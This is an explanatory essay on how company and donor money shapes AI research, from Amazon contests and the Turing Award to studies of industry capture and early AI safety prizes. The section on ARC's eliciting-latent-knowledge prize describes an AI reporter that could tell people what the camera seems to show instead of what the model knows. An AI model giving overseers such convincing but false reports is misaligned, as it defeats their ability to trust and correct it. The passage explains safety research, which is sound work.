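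The Czech team is a clear example of researchers following a sponsor to a new subject. Its adviser, Jan Šedivý, had also led the group that built Alquist. When Amazon changed the subject of its contest from conversation to secure code, the group entered as AlquistCoder and brought in researchers from a security laboratory at the same university. Its experience with language models made the move easier than it might appear, but a conversation group would have been very unlikely to choose this project without Amazon's contest.

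Amazon began a second Nova contest in December 2025, again with ten teams, $250,000 for each team and $700,000 in prizes. According to Amazon Science's *Amazon Nova AI Challenge*, the assistants now had to extend whole web applications over several exchanges with a user. Teams also got access to Nova Forge, a service for building custom versions of Amazon's models. Amazon's list of teams includes all four universities that won money in 2025. They had shown that they could do the work, but repeated selection also gives a few groups a growing advantage in experience and equipment.

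### Amazon and the National Science Foundation

In March 2019 Amazon and the National Science Foundation, a US government agency that funds much of the country's basic research, announced a joint programme on fairness in AI. Each planned to contribute up to $10 million over three years. Projects could study, for example, how to detect when an AI system treats one group of people worse than another, or how to explain its decisions to those affected.

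Amazon had an obvious interest in the subject. Two months earlier, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini had reported that Amazon's face-analysis software classified darker-skinned women as men about 31% of the time. Amazon disputed their method. Its contribution to the NSF programme was tiny compared with the nearly $29 billion it spent on technology and content in 2018.

The Harvard law professor Yochai Benkler objected in *Nature* that May, arguing that companies should not have the power to frame research on how their own systems affect society. He wrote that the NSF had lent Amazon the legitimacy of its review process, and that this weakened public research as a counterweight to research that companies pay for.

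Under the NSF's terms, the agency ran its usual peer review and Amazon had no part in selecting projects. This is a good answer to the fear that Amazon would reject its critics, but not a full answer to Benkler's worry about who framed the questions. The call treated fairness largely as a problem for computer scientists to solve with better methods. A researcher who thought police should not use face recognition at all, however accurate, would have had trouble fitting that view into a proposal.

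The programme made awards in three annual rounds and supported roughly 30 projects, on subjects including criminal justice, education and health. Many concerned decisions by public bodies rather than Amazon's products. It is therefore hard to describe the results as serving those products, but much of the work also posed little threat to them. The NSF might have spent its half on fairness anyway, in which case Amazon roughly doubled the money for a subject that many people outside the company wanted studied.

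### Access as the main award

In late 2025, Google DeepMind and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) launched the AI for Organizations Grand Challenge, a contest for proposals on how AI will change teamwork. More than 200 teams from 156 universities responded, according to Stanford HAI's *Researchers Worldwide Compete to Shape the Future of AI in Organizations* (2026). The prize was $100,000 and the chance to carry out the proposed study in Google DeepMind's offices, with computing time, engineers and mentoring from the company.

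In May 2026 the judges chose Yankai Wang, a Stanford doctoral student, and Amir Goldberg, a professor at Stanford's business school. They plan to train a transformer to predict the next event at work, such as a meeting or a document edit, much as a language model predicts the next word. It would learn from anonymised records of calendars, emails and shared files. Wang hopes it will show where a team is likely to get stuck and let researchers test changes on a simulated organisation.

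Stanford's *How AI could uncover the hidden ways people work together* (2026) reports that Wang already had the idea when he came across the contest. Whether he can answer his question may still depend on the prize. "DeepMind has the data," he said. Few companies would let outsiders study their employees' emails, even for $100,000. But staff at an AI laboratory may work very differently from those at a hospital or a shop. As of August 2026 the project had no findings.

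The judges first scored the proposals without knowing who had written them, then invited 13 teams to present their ideas, which ended the anonymity. Six of the 12 judges worked for Google DeepMind, according to Stanford HAI's *AI for Organizations Grand Challenge*, which also names one Berkeley professor as both a judge and a member of a finalist team. The day after the winners were announced, Stanford HAI (2026) launched a laboratory on AI in organisations with money from Google's charitable arm. Goldberg is one of the laboratory's core faculty members, and one of the judges is a senior adviser. These ties show how quickly a contest can become part of a longer relationship between a company and a university, though they don't mean that the decision was unfair.

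One of the contest's three categories covered AI's human impact at work, but the winner and the four other finalists all proposed ways to help organisations work better, such as finding hidden expertise or measuring how well a team thinks together. None focused on job losses or on workers' objections to having their messages analysed. Without the other proposals, it is impossible to tell whether few teams offered such work or the judges did not select it. The sponsor also benefited from the losing submissions, which helped to inspire *Organizing Intelligence*, a guide to the field that it published with Stanford.

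### Who pays for the Turing Award

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a society of computer scientists, has given the Turing Award since 1966. Intel and Google paid for its $250,000 prize from 2007. In 2014 Google became the only sponsor and raised the prize to $1 million. An ACM committee chooses the winners.

Work on AI won the Turing Award long before Google existed. Marvin Minsky received it for 1969, John McCarthy for 1971, and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon for 1975. Edward Feigenbaum and Raj Reddy shared it for 1994. Judea Pearl won for 2011, for methods of reasoning about probability and cause. Since Google took over the funding, the AI winners have been Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun for deep learning (2018), and Andrew Barto and Richard Sutton for reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards (2024).

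Hinton was working part-time at Google when the ACM announced his Turing Award in March 2019, so the company was paying for a prize to one of its own researchers. But few computer scientists by then doubted the importance of deep learning, and the committee would hardly have needed a sponsor's prompting to recognise it. The award also came years too late to start the deep learning boom. Pearl's Turing Award came in March 2012, a few months before AlexNet won the ImageNet contest, and AlexNet's win attracted far more researchers to deep learning than the award attracted to Pearl's methods.

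### How topics grow after a prize

A few famous cases are weak evidence of the usual effect of honours. In *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021) studied 405 prizes, including the Turing Award, covering about 2,900 awards made between 1970 and 2007. (Uzzi was later on one of the finalist teams in the Google DeepMind contest.) The researchers linked each award to every topic on which the winner had published at least ten papers. This gave them 11,539 topics in 19 disciplines, or about four per award, so the juries probably had not meant to honour some of them.

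For each of these topics, Jin and colleagues found five others in the same discipline that had not won a prize but had grown in the same way over the previous ten years. They matched the topics on six yearly measures:

- the number of papers
- the number of citations
- citations of the topic's leading scientists
- the number of scientists who continued to work on it
- the number of newcomers
- the number of star scientists, meaning the most cited 5% in the discipline.

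They then measured the gap between a prizewinning topic (Y) and the average of its matches (M) in each later year:

gap = ln(Y) − ln(M)

Ten years after the prize, prizewinning topics were producing about 40% more papers on average than their matches (a log gap of 0.335, and e^0.335 ≈ 1.40). They also had 33% more citations, 37% more newcomers and 47% more star scientists, and kept 55% more of their existing researchers. Nearly half of the newcomers were publishing their first paper.

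These are averages, and individual topics varied widely. Only 60% of prizewinning topics grew faster than their matches, compared with about 50% expected by chance, so a sponsor who creates a prize to promote one topic cannot count on a 40% increase.

Jin and colleagues also checked whether research funding could explain the growth. They could do this only for 2,853 topics with grants from the NIH, the American medical research agency. Funding for these topics was no higher than for their matches before the prize, and it stayed level afterwards. This is good evidence that NIH grants did not cause the difference in those fields. It is much weaker evidence about computing, where companies spend heavily on researchers and equipment, which records of medical grants would not capture.

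The type of prize mattered more than whether it came with money. Topics grew more after prizes for recent work and prizes specific to one discipline. A prize with money was associated with 1.9% more growth in citations, compared with 5.3% for a prize specific to one discipline. If the same holds in computing, Google's decision to quadruple the Turing Award money probably did little to change which topics grew, though it may still have been good publicity for Google.

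The main weakness, as in Mancuso and Broström's study, is that matching relies on published work, while jury members also hear conference talks, read unfinished papers and notice which students every department wants to hire. Suppose two topics have grown at the same rate for ten years, but researchers in one have just found a technique that makes experiments ten times cheaper. A well-informed jury might honour that topic, which would have grown faster even without the prize. Jin and colleagues accept that their method does not establish cause.

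The timing also suggests that some of the growth was underway before the award. Prizewinning topics pulled ahead in the first year after it, but researchers must have begun many of that year's papers before the announcement. A gap that kept widening for ten years is easier to attribute to the prize, especially if newcomers chose the topic because of it, but a topic's early success can also attract people without a prize.

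Deep learning would have been difficult to study with this method, because by 2018 few topics in computing could have matched its growth over the previous decade. About 4% of prizewinning topics had no suitable matches and were dropped from the study. Topics that reached a jury's final shortlist and narrowly lost would make a better comparison, since the same well-informed people had thought them promising, but the ACM does not publish a shortlist for the Turing Award.

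## The charge that company money captures AI research, 2017 to 2026

Critics of company funding worry more about the total than about any single award. In 2017 the Campaign for Accountability, an American non-profit group, published a report on academics whose work Google had funded. Google replied that the group took money from Oracle, a company with an interest in hurting Google. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) pointed out in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that with this reply Google accepted the critics' main premise that money from an interested company makes research suspect.

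Critics argue that technology companies fund a large share of the academics who study AI, that this money affects which questions those academics ask, and that the field therefore neglects questions whose answers could hurt the companies. There is good evidence that company money is widespread. Research on food, medicine and tobacco gives strong reasons to expect the money to affect researchers' questions, but there is little direct evidence of this in AI, and even less that the whole field avoids awkward subjects. Critics have since made similar charges against prizes for AI safety and against safety funders whose wealth depends on AI companies' shares.

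### Company money at four universities

Mohamed Abdalla, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, and Moustafa Abdalla, of Harvard Medical School, searched the CVs and websites of 267 computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. They looked for records of grants or awards from 14 companies, including Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI.

Of the 149 professors whose funding could be determined, 77 (52%) had received company money at some point in their careers. The share rises to 84% if past jobs, internships and company-funded doctorates are also counted. The other 118 professors had not published enough information. The share of all 267 professors with direct funding would be 29% if none of those 118 had received a grant or award from the companies, and 73% if all of them had.

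Company funding of professors who had written about the ethics of AI was a particular concern, because governments ask them for advice. Of the 33 with known funding, 19 (58%) had received company grants or awards, and all but one had some financial tie. But 48 of the 83 professors working on any kind of AI (also 58%) had received grants or awards too. The companies seem to have funded AI researchers in general, without favouring those who might criticise them.

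Abdalla and Abdalla argue that professors who need money will adapt their proposals to suit companies. This is plausible, but their figures cannot show it, because they did not compare what funded and unfunded professors studied. They also counted one small award from 15 years earlier the same as a large current grant.

Company ties were common in public debate too. *Nature* and *Science* had published 17 opinion pieces by researchers on AI's effects on society since 2015, and ten had at least one author with a past or present tie. At NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, all but one of the ethics workshops between 2015 and 2019 had an organiser who worked for one of the companies or had recently done so. The exception, on financial services, featured the heads of AI at four big banks.

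### The standard of proof from tobacco and food

The Grey Hoodie Project takes its name from Project Whitecoat, a tobacco industry campaign to recruit friendly scientists. In 1954, as evidence linking smoking to lung cancer reached the public, American tobacco companies promised to support independent research. By 1986, their research council said it had spent more than $130 million on research that led to nearly 2,600 papers. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of tobacco. The people choosing projects, often lawyers, rejected proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. They looked for other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

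Much of this research was sound, and some of it was useful. The public learned what the tobacco companies had intended only when lawsuits forced them to release internal documents. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents about technology companies and say they cannot prove any intent to manipulate. They also accept that most people think technology has done more good than harm, which is not true of cigarettes. They kept the comparison with tobacco partly for its emotional force, because academics who read early drafts could not see how funding might influence them.

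A 2018 review by Alice Fabbri and colleagues, covering industries from food to mining, offers a better standard of proof. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) summarises the 36 studies the review found. Nineteen compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies favoured products and processes they could sell. Seven used internal company documents, and ten asked researchers about their experiences.

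The three kinds of evidence make up for one another's weaknesses. In one analysis of projects sponsored by the food industry, 40% concerned physical inactivity and 10% highly processed food, according to *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise*. Those figures alone might just mean that exercise researchers were more willing to take the money, but documents can reveal a company's reasons. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* describes documents from 1959 to 1971 showing that the sugar industry paid for research on a tooth decay vaccine and on enzymes that break up plaque, which drew attention away from eating less sugar.

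Even in medicine, the evidence is mixed. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* cites several studies that found no significant distortion of academic agendas. It also warns that interviews can miss outside influence because researchers may not notice it.

Some documents about technology companies have leaked. In 2020 Reuters reported that Google had told its scientists to "strike a positive tone" in papers on certain subjects. But those scientists were Google employees, and an employer can give orders that the sponsor of a university grant cannot. No comparable leak shows a company rejecting academic proposals because the results might embarrass it.

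### Dependence on data and computers

A professor who refuses every grant may still need a company's computers. This dependence is central to the broader argument of *The Steep Cost of Capture* (2021) by Meredith Whittaker, who co-founded the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. Whittaker wrote that the celebrated AI advances of the previous decade came mainly from data and computing power held by a few companies, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs, so universities that wanted to study modern AI had to do so on those companies' terms. She compared this to the US military's influence on science during the Cold War, when researchers who objected could suffer for it.

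Whittaker's history fits AlexNet better than the transformer, which was a new design, though it came from Google. According to Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research*, she also objected to more familiar kinds of support, including sponsored doctorates, company offices on campuses and Amazon's fairness programme with the National Science Foundation. *Capital and CHI* (2025) extends the argument to research on how people use computers, under the name "technological capture", but is mainly theoretical.

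Companies have far more computing power than universities. ITPro Today reported that Stanford's language research group had 68 graphics chips in total when Meta was planning to acquire 350,000. Academics often work with company employees to get access to more computing power.

A shortage of chips restricts some kinds of research much more than others. A university group cannot train a model to rival the largest commercial ones, but Raji and Buolamwini needed no such resources to test Amazon's face-analysis software. Dependence on computing power explains well why academics build on the companies' methods, but less well why they would avoid criticising the companies' products.

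Companies' control of data and products threatens critical research more directly. Around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta on experiments with its news feed. During one experiment, Meta temporarily changed the feed to promote more reliable news, including for the comparison group. The ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, argues that this change probably explains the reduced exposure to misinformation that the study reported. Meta says it told the researchers about the changes at the time. Even so, outsiders could not rerun the experiment under normal conditions without Meta's help.

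Whittaker also criticised the main American plan for giving academics more computing power, the National AI Research Resource. She told FedScoop that it would be "a large subsidy going directly to Big Tech". Her colleagues argued in the AI Now Institute's *Democratize AI?* that the government could set it up soon only if it licensed equipment from the same companies. This is a strong objection for anyone who wants to reduce those companies' market power. It is less convincing as an argument about research agendas, because a professor who rents Amazon's computers with public money can still choose what to study, and has more freedom than one who answers Amazon's calls for proposals.

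### Company money in conference papers

Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, looked for company money in papers' acknowledgements instead of on researchers' CVs. They used Scopus, a database of academic publications, to identify the funders acknowledged in 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences between 1998 and 2022. One member of the team checked by hand every funder named in more than ten papers, and software matched the rest against the resulting list of companies. The team counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit as industry, so "Big Tech" in the title is too narrow.

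Companies funded 0.6% of the papers in 1998, 4% in 2016, 11% in 2020 and 9% in 2022. Between 2018 and 2022 they funded about 10% on average, while public and non-profit bodies funded 51%. The remaining papers had no recorded funder. These figures are much lower than those of Abdalla and Abdalla, but the two are compatible because a professor who once won a Google award may write dozens of papers with other money. Acknowledgements can also leave out free computing, data and help from company staff.

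To measure whether researchers favoured company-funded work, the team devised a Citation Preference Ratio:

ratio = citations a group of papers received ÷ citations expected from its share of all papers

Suppose companies funded ten of 100 papers, and researchers cited the 100 papers 1,000 times. The company-funded papers would be expected to receive 100 of those citations. If they received 130, their ratio would be 1.3. A ratio below 1 would mean that researchers cited them less than expected.

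The ratio for company-funded papers had been rising since 2019 and had passed 1 by 2021. Papers with no recorded funder had a higher ratio until 2022, even though their median citation count was only 10, compared with 44 for papers with public or non-profit funding and 86 for company-funded papers. Widely cited old papers whose funding was never recorded may explain part of this discrepancy.

Gnewuch and colleagues also report that 12% of company-funded papers had a high impact, compared with 4% of those with public or non-profit funding. This comparison is misleading because a paper needed 570 citations to count as high-impact in the company-funded group and 893 in the much larger public and non-profit group. These thresholds are the groups' h-indexes. A group's h-index is the largest number h such that h of its papers have at least h citations each, and the percentages are each h-index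 divided by the number of papers in the group. The medians are a better guide, and they are still about twice as high for company-funded papers.

Money may not be the reason for this advantage. Companies can choose researchers who are already successful, and they release software that other people have to cite, such as Meta's PyTorch. The correlation between type of funding and citations was only 0.133. Squaring it shows that funding accounts for less than 2% of the variation in citations, not the 13.3% that Gnewuch and colleagues infer.

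Their claim that company-funded research is insular is also weaker than it sounds. The share of its citations that went to other company-funded papers was two percentage points above the average of this share across all three groups. But the other two groups tended even more strongly to cite papers like their own, so the data contradict the "Greater Insularity" in the paper's full title.

Company-funded papers did cite slightly newer work. The papers they cited were 4.79 years old on average, compared with 4.92 for public and non-profit funding and just over five for papers with no recorded funder. The gap between company and public funding is about seven weeks, and might be due as much to fast-moving subjects such as language models as to anything companies asked for.

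These measures show little about the questions researchers asked. The closest is a count of the academic fields the papers cited. The ten most-cited fields received 77% of the citations in company-funded papers, 75% in those with public or non-profit funding, and 72% in the rest. The same four fields led in every group. Company-funded papers cited more linguistics, while those with public or non-profit funding cited more theory. The higher share in company-funded papers is evidence of a slightly narrower focus, but a count of fields cannot distinguish a paper that makes face recognition more accurate from one that examines wrongful arrests if both cite computer vision.

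### Undisclosed ties in social media research

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, came closer to comparing the questions themselves. They collected 295 articles on social media from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals, then searched public records for the authors' ties to Meta, X, Google and Microsoft. They counted a tie if it fell within the journal's required disclosure period, which is three years at *Nature*, four at *PNAS* and five at *Science*.

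The researchers found industry ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% of the articles revealed a tie to readers. Among 227 articles whose authors declared no competing interests, 42% had at least one tie. UC Irvine's *Nearly one-third of social media research has undisclosed ties to industry* (2026) takes its headline from *Science*, which covered the study.

The most common undisclosed tie was a past collaboration with a company employee. A scientist who wrote one paper with someone at Microsoft may honestly not have considered it a conflict of interest. But authors left out funding and employment about as often. Disclosure seems to be stricter in nutrition research. Fabbri, Chartres and Bero found in *Study sponsorship and the nutrition research agenda* that 95% of 121 studies of diet and obesity disclosed their funding and 90% disclosed conflicts of interest, although such statements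 can be incomplete.

Company ties were concentrated among a few people. Of the 1,210 authors, 21% had ties, and a tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the years of company funding and collaboration. Authors with six or more of the articles almost always had ties. Of the academics who edited the articles, 34% also had ties, which none of the published articles mentioned.

Public records also miss most company funding. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compared them with the editors' CVs and found that the records showed only 14% of the years in which a company had funded an editor. Acknowledgements in AI papers may be more complete, but if they omit a similar share of company funding, the 10% figure from Gnewuch and colleagues is far too low.

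To compare topics, the researchers sorted the articles into five groups by the sources they cited. If ties were unrelated to subject, about half the articles in each group should have had one. The share was roughly half for mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. Ties were more common in research on why people share misinformation and less common in research on platform dynamics, which is more likely to reveal harm caused by the platforms.

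A critic of the companies would have predicted this pattern. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) had described "industrial distraction", in which a company funds sound research on causes of a problem other than its own products. Coca-Cola, for example, funded work on exercise and obesity. A social media company might likewise prefer studies of why users share false headlines to studies of how its algorithm spreads them.

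Other explanations are more innocent. Researchers who want to test warning labels on posts have a practical reason to work with a platform, whatever the platform's motives. Bak-Coleman and colleagues accept that they cannot tell whether companies changed researchers' interests or supported researchers whose interests already suited them. Their result is still the best evidence in this debate that company ties are associated with safer research questions, though it concerns social media and not AI as a whole.

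Disclosure would make such comparisons easier. Abdalla and Abdalla want all researchers to publish their complete funding history, since missing information was their biggest obstacle. They doubt this would be enough, because disclosing a conflict does not remove it. They also suggest separating AI ethics research from computer science departments, so that technical researchers could keep taking company money while those who judge the technology did not.

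### How well the replies hold up

Defenders of company funding can argue that its apparent influence is a selection effect, in which companies fund researchers whose work already suits them. The evidence is consistent with this, and it would mean that individual researchers did not change their views for money. But selection can still change a field. Suppose 100 researchers each write one paper a year, 20 on users' behaviour and 80 on platform design. If a company funds the 20 and they double their output, the share of papers about users rises from 20% to 33%.

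The 80 papers on design would still exist, however, so the public would be worse off only if the extra papers took jobs, journal space or attention from the others. The social media study gives some reason to worry about attention. Articles on misinformation received half as many academic citations each as those on platform dynamics, but there were nearly twice as many of them, and together they attracted considerably more public attention.

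Many awards, including Amazon's to professors, are also gifts without conditions, which gives researchers some protection, as a tobacco case shows. Philip Morris International made its support for the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World conditional on research into "tobacco harm reduction", a much narrower subject than tobacco control. The original agreement called the foundation "free from influence", but a 2020 revision changed this to "free from improper influence", according to *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World's scientific outputs*. An unrestricted gift has no such condition, but the company still decides who gets the next one, and academics with years of support have more to lose by annoying it. To find out whether this matters, researchers would have to compare how often companies renew support for their critics and for other recipients.

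Some academics criticise companies that have supported them. Mohamed Abdalla had been an intern at Google, and part of his funding came from an institute that gets about a third of its money from industry. Two of Bak-Coleman's co-authors belong to a University of Washington centre that has received money from Microsoft. Industry ties therefore do not always prevent criticism, but these cases cannot show how many funded researchers decided against writing a critical paper.

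In the best-known case on the other side, the AI researcher Timnit Gebru lost her job at Google in 2020 in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. She later founded the Distributed AI Research Institute with $3.7 million from charitable foundations. Her experience is a good reason to distrust research that companies publish about their own products, but it is weaker evidence about the effect of grants, because Google had far more power over her than it has over a professor with a secure job.

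Another defence is that academics have too little public money to turn companies down. This defence is much stronger for work that needs thousands of chips or a company's private data than for AI research in general. In the conference data, public and non-profit bodies funded about five times as many papers as companies did, and the most frequent funder was the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme. These figures are also evidence against the idea that companies control AI research mainly through grants.

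Finally, companies and the public often want the same things, such as accurate translation and secure software. The similar spread of fields under every kind of funding fits this view, but it also fits Whittaker's, since publicly funded researchers might be following the companies' lead. Averages across all of AI are unlikely to show which view is right, because most AI papers don't threaten anyone's business. Comparing company-funded research with other research would reveal much more on narrower questions where company and public interests differ, such as whether police should use face recognition at all.

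## The first prizes and grants for AI safety, 2015 to 2023

AI companies' interests could easily differ from the public's when it comes to research on the dangers of advanced AI. At first, most of the money for outside researchers came from a few people with technology fortunes, not from AI companies. By December 2023, when OpenAI offered $10 million in grants to outsiders, these donors had tried open calls for proposals and prizes for ideas, for test questions, and for changing the donors' own minds.

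### Elon Musk's grants

In January 2015 Elon Musk, whose fortune came from PayPal, Tesla and SpaceX, promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from powerful technologies. Few academics took AI safety seriously at the time. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says in Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* that until quite recently most of them dismissed alignment as "very fringe". Alignment is the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue what people intend.

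Nearly 300 teams applied, and in July the institute divided about $7 million among 37 projects. About $1.2 million of this came from Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. The largest grant, $1.5 million, went to a new Oxford and Cambridge centre for research on AI policy, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. The other grants averaged about $150,000.

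The topics varied widely. Several teams studied how a system could learn what people want by watching them. Others worked on AI's economic effects, software that explains its decisions, and human control of autonomous weapons. Later donors seem to have had narrower interests. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, a scholarly chapter on this kind of giving, describes it as "unusually focused on technical, rather than social issues".

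Some of the projects led to well-known research. Stuart Russell's group at Berkeley acknowledged the institute's money in a 2016 paper on robots that know they share a person's goal but have to work out what it is from what the person does. Owain Evans and colleagues had a person watch a program learn Atari games and block any move that would cause a catastrophe, then trained a second program to take over the blocking. Katja Grace received one of the smaller grants, and she and her colleagues later surveyed 352 machine-learning researchers about when AI would outperform people.

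Russell, Bostrom and Grace were interested in AI safety before Musk's donation, so the grants probably sped up their work more than they redirected it. The money may have affected their colleagues more, since they could now see a respectable way to pay for such research. In 2016 Russell founded a centre for this research at Berkeley, mainly with money from Open Philanthropy.

### A prize for ideas

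In January 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit founded by the former OpenAI researcher Paul Christiano, offered prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for ideas about "eliciting latent knowledge", which means getting a model to report the information it holds. ARC depended on donors, and Open Philanthropy was an early backer.

ARC explained the problem with an imaginary vault that holds a diamond. An AI system runs the vault's defences, and a person checks on the diamond through a camera. Part of the system, the predictor, has learned to predict what the camera will show after any series of actions. The system chooses the actions whose predicted video looks best to the person. But a thief could take the diamond and put a photograph of it in front of the camera, and the video would look just as good. The predictor might have information about the theft that the person lacks.

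ARC wanted to train another program, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there. People can supply correct answers for training only in cases they understand. A reporter that accurately translates the predictor's internal state would get all of those cases right, but so would one that gives the answer a person watching the video would believe. The two reporters' answers differ only when the video fools people, which are the cases people cannot label correctly.

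Contestants had to propose a way of training that would produce the honest reporter. ARC's researchers then looked for a counterexample, meaning any plausible way the proposal could fail. For instance, a contestant might propose training several reporters separately and trusting them only when they agree. An obvious counterexample is that they could all agree by imitating the same person. A proposal could still win money if ARC's researchers had to find a new counterexample to defeat it.

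ARC received 197 proposals. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000, for a total of $274,000, or about $1,400 per proposal. Nobody won $50,000. The organisers said that some entries contained ideas new to them, but that most explored approaches they had already considered. They had also underestimated how many contestants would arrive at the same ideas. Brian Wright's model of prizes predicts this duplicated effort, though each contestant had at least learned the problem well enough to work on it.

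The contest also helped ARC find talented newcomers. Sam Marks, then a doctoral student in mathematics at Harvard, won $20,000 and later worked on similar problems at Anthropic. Other researchers worked on the question without a prize. In December 2022 Collin Burns and colleagues published a way to find, without human labels, a signal inside a language model that indicates whether a statement is true. They searched for a signal that gave a statement and its negation probabilities adding up to one.

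### A prize for tasks that larger models fail

Researchers at New York University, the safety non-profit FAR AI and elsewhere opened the Inverse Scaling Prize in June 2022. They could test each entry on a computer, whereas ARC's researchers had to judge ideas by argument. The prize pool came from the Future Fund, which gave away money that Sam Bankman-Fried and his colleagues had made from their cryptocurrency exchange, FTX.

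Language models usually get better at a task as they grow larger and train on more data. The contest paid for examples of tasks on which they get worse, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) explains that the organisers wanted these examples because models learn by predicting human text, and if that training encourages a bad habit, a more powerful model might have the habit more strongly.

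In one winning task, called hindsight neglect, the model must judge whether someone was right to take a bet. For example, a bet with a 10% chance of winning $50 and a 90% chance of losing $10 loses $4 on average, so taking it is a mistake even if the person wins. The prompt first gives examples in which good bets won and bad bets lost, then presents a bet whose result did not match its odds. Larger models were more likely to judge that bet by its result. *Agentic Large Language Models (2026)* still uses this task to explain inverse scaling.

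Each entry needed at least 300 examples and results from several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3. The organisers then ran it on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, so a task that only exploited a quirk of GPT-3 would fail. They also paid people to check samples of the winning tasks' answers, since a contestant could have created inverse scaling by marking right answers as wrong. The checkers agreed with at least 98% of the answers they saw.

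The contest attracted 99 submissions over two rounds. The organisers awarded 11 third prizes of $5,000, one more than planned, but no second prizes of $20,000 and no grand prize of $100,000, because no task met their standards for strength and importance. They therefore awarded $55,000 of a possible $250,000 or so. McKenzie and colleagues sorted the winning tasks by the probable cause of failure:

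| Probable cause | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The model prefers memorised text to its instructions | 4 | Finish a phrase that starts like a famous quotation but should end differently |
| The model imitates bad patterns in its training text | 1 | Conclude that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false" |
| The model does an easier task instead | 4 | Answer ordinary questions after someone has added "not" to them |
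| The examples in the prompt are correct but misleading | 2 | Judge a bet by its odds and not its result |

Some of these trends soon reversed. Google researchers tested the tasks on larger models in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) and found that performance on six of the 11 fell and then rose as models grew. With one worked example in the prompt, every task that had shown inverse scaling became U-shaped or flat. OpenAI's GPT-4 also did well on hindsight neglect, but it failed at least one question from another task, which asked it to repeat a sentence without correcting a spelling mistake.

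The reversals weaken the idea that larger models will keep getting worse at these tasks, but the contest was still useful. McKenzie and colleagues reasonably concluded that trends in small models are an unreliable guide to large ones, which would have been hard to learn without a set of tasks to follow as models grew.

Researchers also kept using the results after the contest ended. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute (2025)* cites the prize's datasets as a motive for building tasks on which models do worse when they reason for longer. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models (2026)* reports 115 questions in ordinary benchmarks on which larger models did worse than smaller ones. These made up between 4% and 11% of each benchmark. Selecting questions because large models failed them exaggerates the effect, but the pattern appeared in four model families.

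### The Future Fund's offer to change its mind

On 23 September 2022 the Future Fund announced much larger prizes, this time for anyone whose published argument moved the fund's estimates about AI far enough. Nick Beckstead, who led the fund, explained that it might spend hundreds of millions of dollars based on difficult judgments about AI that outsiders had not examined closely enough. He thought it was possible that "all of this AI stuff is a misguided sideshow", or that the fund should be doing more.

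Two of the questions were about when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive, roughly meaning AI that could do any human job for $25 an hour or less. The third was about the danger if it arrived by 2070. These were the terms:

| Question | Fund's estimate | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will people lose control of AGI, causing extinction or similar lasting harm? | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
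| Will AGI arrive by 2043? | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| Will AGI arrive by 2100? | 60% | 30% | No such prize |

The fund also promised at least $50,000 for each of the three most informative entries and $15,000 for several others. Someone who agreed with the fund's views could win $200,000 by writing the new standard work on one of the questions.

Readers of Beckstead's announcement objected that an argument that moved the first estimate from 15% to 8% would be very useful but would miss the $500,000 threshold. One reader proposed paying in proportion to the change. Another replied that a shift a tenth as large was worth only about a hundredth as much, because it would affect few of the fund's decisions and improve each only slightly.

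Another reader thought the three-month deadline would suit people who had already worked out or written down an argument. If so, the prize would get unpublished ideas published but produce little new research. People who disagreed with the fund also had reason to doubt that they could persuade it. One pointed out that Open Philanthropy had published outside experts' critical reviews of reports Beckstead relied on, apparently with little effect. One of the reports' authors replied that the reviews were more positive than this suggested, and that he had explained why he still disagreed with the reviewers.

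The most serious objection was that the rules rewarded people for changing the fund's estimates and not for questioning its framing. If a researcher showed that nothing anyone could do now would reduce the danger, the fund would have good reason to spend its money elsewhere, but its 15% estimate would stay the same. Readers listed other arguments that seemed out of scope, such as that pandemics or wars mattered more, or that nobody should base decisions on forecasts so far ahead. Beckstead had said he wanted to know if the fund was focusing on the wrong aspects of the problem. An entrant who showed this could perhaps win $50,000 for an informative analysis, while one who changed the fund's estimate could win $1.5 million.

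To check its own fairness, the fund arranged for a panel of superforecasters, people with exceptional records of predicting events, to read a selection of entries independently. If the panel thought an entrant deserved one of the largest prizes and the fund had refused it, the entrant could still get at least $200,000. But the fund did not promise to read every entry, and relied partly on people it trusted to point out good ones.

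Nobody found out whether the prizes would work, because FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November, seven weeks after the announcement, and the fund's staff resigned. Beckstead added a note that the prizes would very probably not be paid. Besides the usual risk in an inducement prize of losing to a better entry, contestants had taken the risk that the sponsor would become insolvent.

### Open Philanthropy's replacement

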